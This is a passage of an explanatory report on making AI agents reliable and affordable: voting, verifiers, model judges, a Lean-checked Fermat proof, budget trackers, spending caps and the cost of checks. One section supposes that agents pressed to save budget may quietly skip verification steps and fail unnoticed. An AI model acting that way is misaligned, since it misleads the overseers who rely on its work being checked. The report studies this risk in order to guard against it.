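The share of questions that every model gets wrong limits all such methods. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this share $\beta$. A vote, or a router that picks one model for each question, can only return an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%, so pairwise figures can underestimate how often every model fails. When science questions were asked without their multiple-choice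 options, all the models tested got the same 12.7% wrong.

Even the improvement that limit allows is hard to achieve. On a mixed set of easier questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the limit was 96.7%. Trained routers gained almost none of that difference, and some did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5 mini, asked to choose a model for each question, chose the same one every time. A company can calculate the limit from a set of graded requests before it builds anything, and if its best model is already close, extra models aren't worth their cost.

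### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well when each step is very small. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that tried to produce the whole solution alone had become unreliable after five or six disks.

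The team's system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for every move:

1. The harness sends the model a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other answer.
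5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chances of getting one step right and all $s$ steps right are

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad P_{\text{all}} = \left(P_{\text{step}}\right)^s$$

With 99% accuracy per step and no voting, the chance of finishing a million steps without an error is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes at each step raises that chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

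With a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini made every move correctly. The run needed more than three million model calls, at least three per move. This small model, which has no reasoning mode, was the cheapest choice among the commercial models because it made few enough errors for voting to correct. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, since separate calls rarely produce exactly the same long sequence.

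Shared errors nearly caused problems here too, and one move took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model read one list backwards, mistaking disk 14 at the bottom for the disk on top. Discarding long responses and badly formatted ones reduced such errors. The team's analysis found that if the harness had accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes would both have been wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce. A format error can therefore be a sign that the model is confused, and constrained decoding would hide it.

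### Why most business tasks don't divide this way

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt contains a complete strategy, the next call needs only the position of the disks, and each step has exactly one right move. Knowing the right moves also let Meyerson and colleagues measure the error rate beforehand. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but chose it to test whether models can carry out a long plan without making a mistake. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, likewise describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan".

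In the water-bottle case, there is no plan until the agent understands what the customer wants, which depends on the whole conversation. All the voters may misread an ambiguous message in the same way. The number of steps also depends on the customer's replies. If a company can describe every step as completely as the puzzle's strategy does, it can often write the steps in code instead of using votes. Voting also left much of the variation in place in the Beer Game, a task with repeated decisions, even with up to 100 answers per vote.

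The method best suits tasks that follow a fixed procedure but need some understanding of language at each step, such as sorting thousands of survey answers into set categories. Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting models divide the task themselves. With enough votes, the models multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. The researchers consider it an open question which important tasks can't be divided this way.

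### Retrying until a check accepts

Instead of comparing runs with each other, the harness can pass each answer to a verifier, which may be a test, a proof checker, a model or a person, and try again until the verifier accepts one. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.285}{0.355} \approx 80\%$$

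This is a great improvement on 30%, but further attempts don't raise it, because each one has the same chance of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |

With ten attempts, the agent almost always delivers an answer, but it delivers a wrong one nearly three times as often as with one attempt. If the agent could pass the request to a person instead, a single attempt may be better.

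Making the verifier stricter helps much more than letting the harness retry more times. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, 98% of the answers it accepted would be right, up from 80%. If it instead accepted every right answer rather than 95% of them, that share would rise only to 81%.

In practice, retries can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them are easy, with 55% of attempts right, and the other half are hard, with 5% right. The average is still 30%, and 80% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. But hard requests need more attempts, and only a third of the answers the verifier eventually accepts for them are right. With unlimited retries, the overall share falls to 63%. Allowing only two or three attempts before passing the request to a person avoids much of this drop.

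The calculation also assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. If the verifier misreads the refund policy the same way the agent does, it will accept far more than 10% of the answers based on that misreading.

### Model judges

A model is the easiest verifier to set up because it can read almost any kind of output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how well nine models from seven developers judge on their own and as a panel. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

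| | Best single judge | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, another source | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits a story | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 95.5% | 92.7% |

The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones on the main set, according to the formula for effective voters. The highest correlations were between judges from different companies, such as Claude and Gemini, so using models from several developers did not solve the problem. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased their shared errors. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

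Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed and counted a judge as wrong if it chose a defensible minority reading. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025. They did much better at choosing between chatbot answers, a task closer to checking an agent's work, but the panel was still worth only two independent votes, and all nine judges showed some preference for the answer in the first position. The experiments don't test whether judges prefer text from their own model, which would be a further problem for a company that uses one model both to do the work and to check it.

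A panel can still be useful for flagging disputed cases, which a company could send to a person. On the main set, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed, but only 63.1% of the time when they didn't. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right, though, since 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. With independent judges of the same accuracy, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

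Judging an answer can be harder when there is no reference answer to compare it with. METR had models score philosophical arguments in November 2026, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Debate between models isn't a dependable check either. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) restricts its mathematical guarantees to checks that never certify a wrong answer, and excludes debate because a debater's message can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

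### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

An exact verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so retries cannot deliver one. If 30% of attempts are right and the verifier accepts all of them, ten independent attempts produce a right answer 97% of the time. In the other 3%, the harness can detect that it has no answer to deliver. Pass@k is therefore the right measure of such a system.

Proof checkers such as Lean, the language that Sankar and colleagues used to verify their gate, come closest to this ideal. In September 2026, agents running Claude completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean rejected every proof with a gap, so nobody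 had to trust the agents to get each theorem right.

The company then repeated the work with less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, which was given the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it to prove. Each agent wrote a proof in its own copy of the files, checked it with Lean and submitted it to a shared collection, where a grader checked it again. A shared database recorded who was working on what. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as before and producing a proof one seventh as long.

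This task is much harder than the Towers of Hanoi, and the agents had to find the smaller steps themselves, although Anthropic gave them the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the September proof. They didn't need a vote, because one accepted proof of a statement is enough, however many other attempts fail.

Lean can't organize the work. In the September project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work, and a platform that kept a map of unproved statements solved this. People also have to make sure that each statement means what they intended, as they do with formal rules for gates. Lean doesn't control what else an agent does to the computer it works on, so Anthropic kept the agents off the internet and had a classifier check every command before it ran.

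Software tests are the nearest equivalent in most companies. A test gives an exact result for the cases it runs, but wrong code can pass if no test covers the case it gets wrong, as with the Copilot agent's unsafe search feature. Tests therefore have a false acceptance rate above zero, and an agent that keeps retrying will eventually find some of the gaps. Adding a test for each gap found lowers that rate for every later run, which is harder to do with a model judge.

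### Work without an exact check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that successes such as the Fermat proof are much evidence of how AI will perform on less tidy work. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These early results show a gap at one point in time, so they don't establish that it is growing.

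Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models' measured performance on checkable tasks continued to improve exponentially, but when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. It attributes the gap to reinforcement learning's need for a way to score attempts, which is readily available in mathematics and programming but not for a task such as choosing a research direction.

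The software that scores a model's answers during training can also check the agent's output in production. Tasks with a good check therefore get better-trained models as well as retries that can filter out the remaining errors. On open-ended tasks, both benefits are smaller, and the model judges that could replace the check tend to share the errors they are supposed to catch.

Much office work falls between these extremes. A market report as a whole has no exact check, but code can confirm that its totals add up and that each quoted figure appears in the source document. For the refund, code can check the refund amount and whether the item belongs to the order. Only the customer knows whether they meant the bottle or the chair, so asking them to press a confirmation button is more reliable than taking a vote among nine models.

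## How costs and budgets shape control

A vote among nine models also costs about nine times as much as one answer, and most other controls add something to the bill. An agent's own spending is hard to predict too, since it can vary widely between runs of the same task. Cost feedback is information about the money, tokens or calls an agent has spent. A company can use it in three ways:

- The harness shows it to the agent during a run, so that the agent can plan around what is left.
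- Developers build it into the training reward, so that attempts that overspend score lower.
- The operator uses it to cap what a run may spend, or to route requests to cheaper or more expensive models.

### Showing the agent its budget

Agents normally get no running total of their tool calls. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Budget Tracker, an addition to the harness that supplies one. Each run starts with brief advice on what to do when much or little of the budget remains. After every tool result, the harness adds the number of calls used and remaining, and tells the agent to make the best use of the remaining calls. The model's weights don't change, so any awareness of the budget comes from the prompt.

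The agents in this table had the same limits with and without the tracker:

| Model and task | Limit on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard web research | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard web research | 100 per tool | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, hard web research | 100 per tool | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ²-bench retail | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
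| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ²-bench retail | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixing software bugs | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixing software bugs | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

In web research, agents without the tracker left most of their budget unused. With 100 searches available, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14 on average, then stopped because it concluded that it had the answer or was stuck. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it got 12.8% of questions right at 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker and with the higher limit, its accuracy was about the same, but each question cost 9.9 cents.

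The retail agent also became more consistent with the tracker. At a limit of 50 calls, its pass^4 rose from 26% to 36%, for about 5% more money. This gain is uncertain because pass^4 with the tracker was only 29% at a limit of 30 calls, even though the agent made about seven calls per task at either limit. Seeing a higher limit may have changed how the agent worked, but the difference between 29% and 36% is only eight of 114 tasks and could be chance.

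### Predicting what a task still needs

An agent that tracks its spending may still be unable to estimate how much more it needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording runs without a budget limit. The researchers then showed each model its own runs up to a certain turn and asked it to estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible within the budget. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

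In successful runs, no model's predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost much more than half the time on any task. All five models guessed too low more often than too high on all four tasks. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth. A model that was better at a task was not always better at estimating its cost. Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs (72%), but GPT-5.2 Instant, which fixed 58%, gave better ranges.

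The warnings are still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the first verdict of "impossible" would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. If 100 runs cost $0.50 each and 20 fail, the harness would at best save $6.40 and lose 1.6 successes, or $4 saved per lost success, even with the largest saving and the smallest loss. For cheap runs, the warning itself may matter more than the tokens saved, because a person who knows that a run is failing can take over.

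Training improved the verdicts more than the ranges. Fine-tuning on the puzzle raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% before training to 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the model either called every task impossible or produced invalid output. Estimators trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another, so a company would probably have to train an estimator on its own work.

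### Putting a price on a tool call

A prompt can also state what each call costs. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the stated price of a web search from nothing to $10,000. At $50 each, for example, the budget covered 200 searches. The money was imaginary, and nothing stopped a model from overspending.

In one version, the prompt included the number of searches the model could still afford. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 reacted only weakly to the price. In the other version, the models had to calculate how many searches they had left from the price and the searches already made, and none stayed within budget. The harness can do this calculation in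 one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it to the model. The detailed budget results cover open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

They were also bad at choosing which questions needed a search. For models with open weights, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model could answer a question without searching, then allocated searches to the questions where the predicted need was greatest. With searches allowed on 40% of questions, this raised Gemma 3 27B's score on one set of questions from 0.67 to 0.71. The gains were similar for most of the other models.

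### Rewards that adapt to any budget

Small models may need training before a displayed budget helps them much. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters completed only 19% and 37% of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step limit, even though they saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Training them only on task success helped, but they often exceeded the budget.

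The team therefore made the reward depend on the budget and changed the budget from one training run to the next, so that the model would learn to follow whatever number the prompt contained. They compared several rewards. Suppose the limit is ten steps and the agent makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Reward for success only | Zero for overspending | −1 for overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 8 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
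| Fails in 9 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds in 12 steps | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails in 14 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The training method, a variant of GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average. With the −1 penalty, the attempt that fails in nine steps scores 0.25 above average, so training makes failing on time more likely. With the milder penalty, the same attempt scores 0.25 below average.

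The results fit this arithmetic. The −1 penalty generally kept the most runs within budget, but its success rate within the limit was on average 6.0 points below the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the milder penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit. Stopping training attempts at the limit did worse still, with an average gap of 7.6 points, because the agent couldn't learn from anything past that point. Penalizing both the frequency and the size of overspending gave the smallest average gap, 2.9 points, but with one random seed per setting, this is only weak evidence that it works better than the simple zero reward.

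The better-trained agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. None of the training rewards kept every run within its budget, so a company that needs a firm limit still has to enforce it.

### What a cap cuts off

A spending cap in the harness works regardless of how the agent reasons, like the order limit in the Beer Game. Before each call, the harness adds the call's maximum possible cost to the total so far and blocks the call if the sum exceeds the cap. With a cap of $2 per run, a thousand runs can't cost more than $2,000.

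But the harness can't detect whether the agent is one step from finishing. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit from 70 calls to 50 for the bug-fixing agent without a tracker, the average cost per task fell only from 21.6 to 18.5 cents, while the share of bugs it fixed fell from 63% to 37%. Each fixed bug therefore cost 50 cents instead of 34. With the tracker, each fixed bug cost 34 cents even at the 50-call limit, so telling an agent about its limit can offset much of the harm from lowering it.

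A cap is more dangerous when the agent changes data as it goes. If the run ends after the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it has booked the new one, the customer is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The harness can avoid this by starting a group of linked changes only if the remaining budget covers all of them. When the budget runs out, the harness can pass the saved state to a person instead of discarding it.

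### Whether agents that save skip checks

An agent under pressure to save can also skip steps that won't be missed right away, such as rereading a booking before changing it or rerunning the tests. This could do more damage than a cap, because a run that hits its cap fails visibly, while an agent that skips a check to finish in time can fail without anyone noticing.

Direct evidence that agents do this is hard to find, but checks clearly help. Liu and colleagues built a larger system in which the agent compares each proposed answer with every condition in the question. Removing this step lowered accuracy on the hard web questions from 18.7% to 15.4%, though only by about a point on two smaller sets. The system adjusts how thoroughly it verifies according to the remaining budget, so its reduced checking is by design.

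Lamb and colleagues' budget-trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The prompt recommended combining calls, which is a sensible way to save steps. But an agent that sends two calls together can't look at the first result before deciding on the second, which matters if the second call issues a refund.

The retail experiment with Budget Tracker suggests the opposite. At the limit of ten calls, the agent with the tracker made fewer calls (5.4 instead of 6.3) and succeeded more often, so it evidently didn't skip anything essential. However, the tracker instructs agents to use their resources well, which is different from using as few as possible. Until somebody tests an instruction to minimize resource use, the cautious choice is to have the harness run the required checks without counting them against the agent's budget.

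### What a check is worth

Suppose a run costs $0.50 and fails 20% of the time, and a failure that nobody notices costs $50. The expected cost of a run is then $0.50 + 0.20 \times 50 = 10.50$ dollars, almost all of it from failures. Now add a check that costs $0.20 and catches three quarters of the failures, which go to a person for a $5 review:

| | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run | | $0.50 |
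| Check | | $0.20 |
| Reviews of caught failures | 0.20 × 0.75 × $5 | $0.75 |
| Failures the check misses | 0.20 × 0.25 × $50 | $2.50 |
| Total | | $3.95 |

If the check also flags 10% of the correct runs, the extra reviews add $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 0.40$ dollars per run, for a total of $4.35. Sending every run to a reviewer without any check would cost $5.50, so using the check is cheaper as long as it flags fewer than about 39% of correct runs.

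These figures assume that reviewers correct every failure. If they catch only half the failures in the output they review, the arrangement with the check costs $7.70 before counting false alarms, and reviewing everything costs $10.50, the same as having no control.

In general, let $p$ be the failure rate, $d$ the share of failures the check catches, $\alpha$ the share of correct runs it flags, $k$ its price, $r$ the price of a review and $L$ the loss from an unnoticed failure. If reviews always work, the check pays for itself when

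$$k + (1-p)\,\alpha\, r < p\,d\,(L - r)$$

The right side is $6.75 in the example, far more than the check costs. If a better model fails only 1% of the time, the right side falls to $0.34, and the same check is worth having only if it flags fewer than about 3% of correct runs. A company should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it changes models, because a check that used to save money may no longer do so.

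The same reasoning applies to model routing. Suppose the usual model handles simple requests for $0.50 each with a 2% failure rate, and a small model handles them for $0.05 each with a 3% failure rate. If each failure loses $50 and there is no check, the expected cost per request is $1.50 for the usual model and $1.55 for the small one, so one extra failure per hundred requests cancels out the 90% discount. If a failure loses only $5, the small model is much cheaper, at $0.20 against $0.60.

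### What falling prices make affordable

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

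If the prices in the example fell 13-fold, the run would cost about 4 cents and the check 1.5 cents. The total would drop only from $3.95 to $3.30, because most of it comes from reviews and missed failures. The larger benefit is that the company could afford a better check. Suppose a check that uses ten times as much compute catches 90% of failures. At the old prices it would cost $2 and raise the total to $4.40. At the new prices it would cost 15 cents and lower the total to $2.09.

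Cheaper models therefore help most with controls that need many model calls, such as judging every action or comparing several runs, although extra judges add little when they make the same errors. They also make large tests affordable. The 299 runs needed to support a claim of 99% reliability would cost about $150 at $0.50 each, and under $12 after a 13-fold drop in price. Gates written in ordinary code hardly benefit, because they already cost almost nothing to run.

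A company may not see savings of this size. The 13-fold figure compares the cheapest ways of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to less than 5-fold a year two years later. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that posted prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running the most capable models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

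These results are compatible because they measure different purchases. A company gets the large savings if it keeps the task fixed and switches to the cheapest model that does the task well enough, which means testing each new model. If the company always buys the strongest model and lets it reason for longer, the bill may rise. In both cases the $5 review still costs $5, and people still have to label the test cases.
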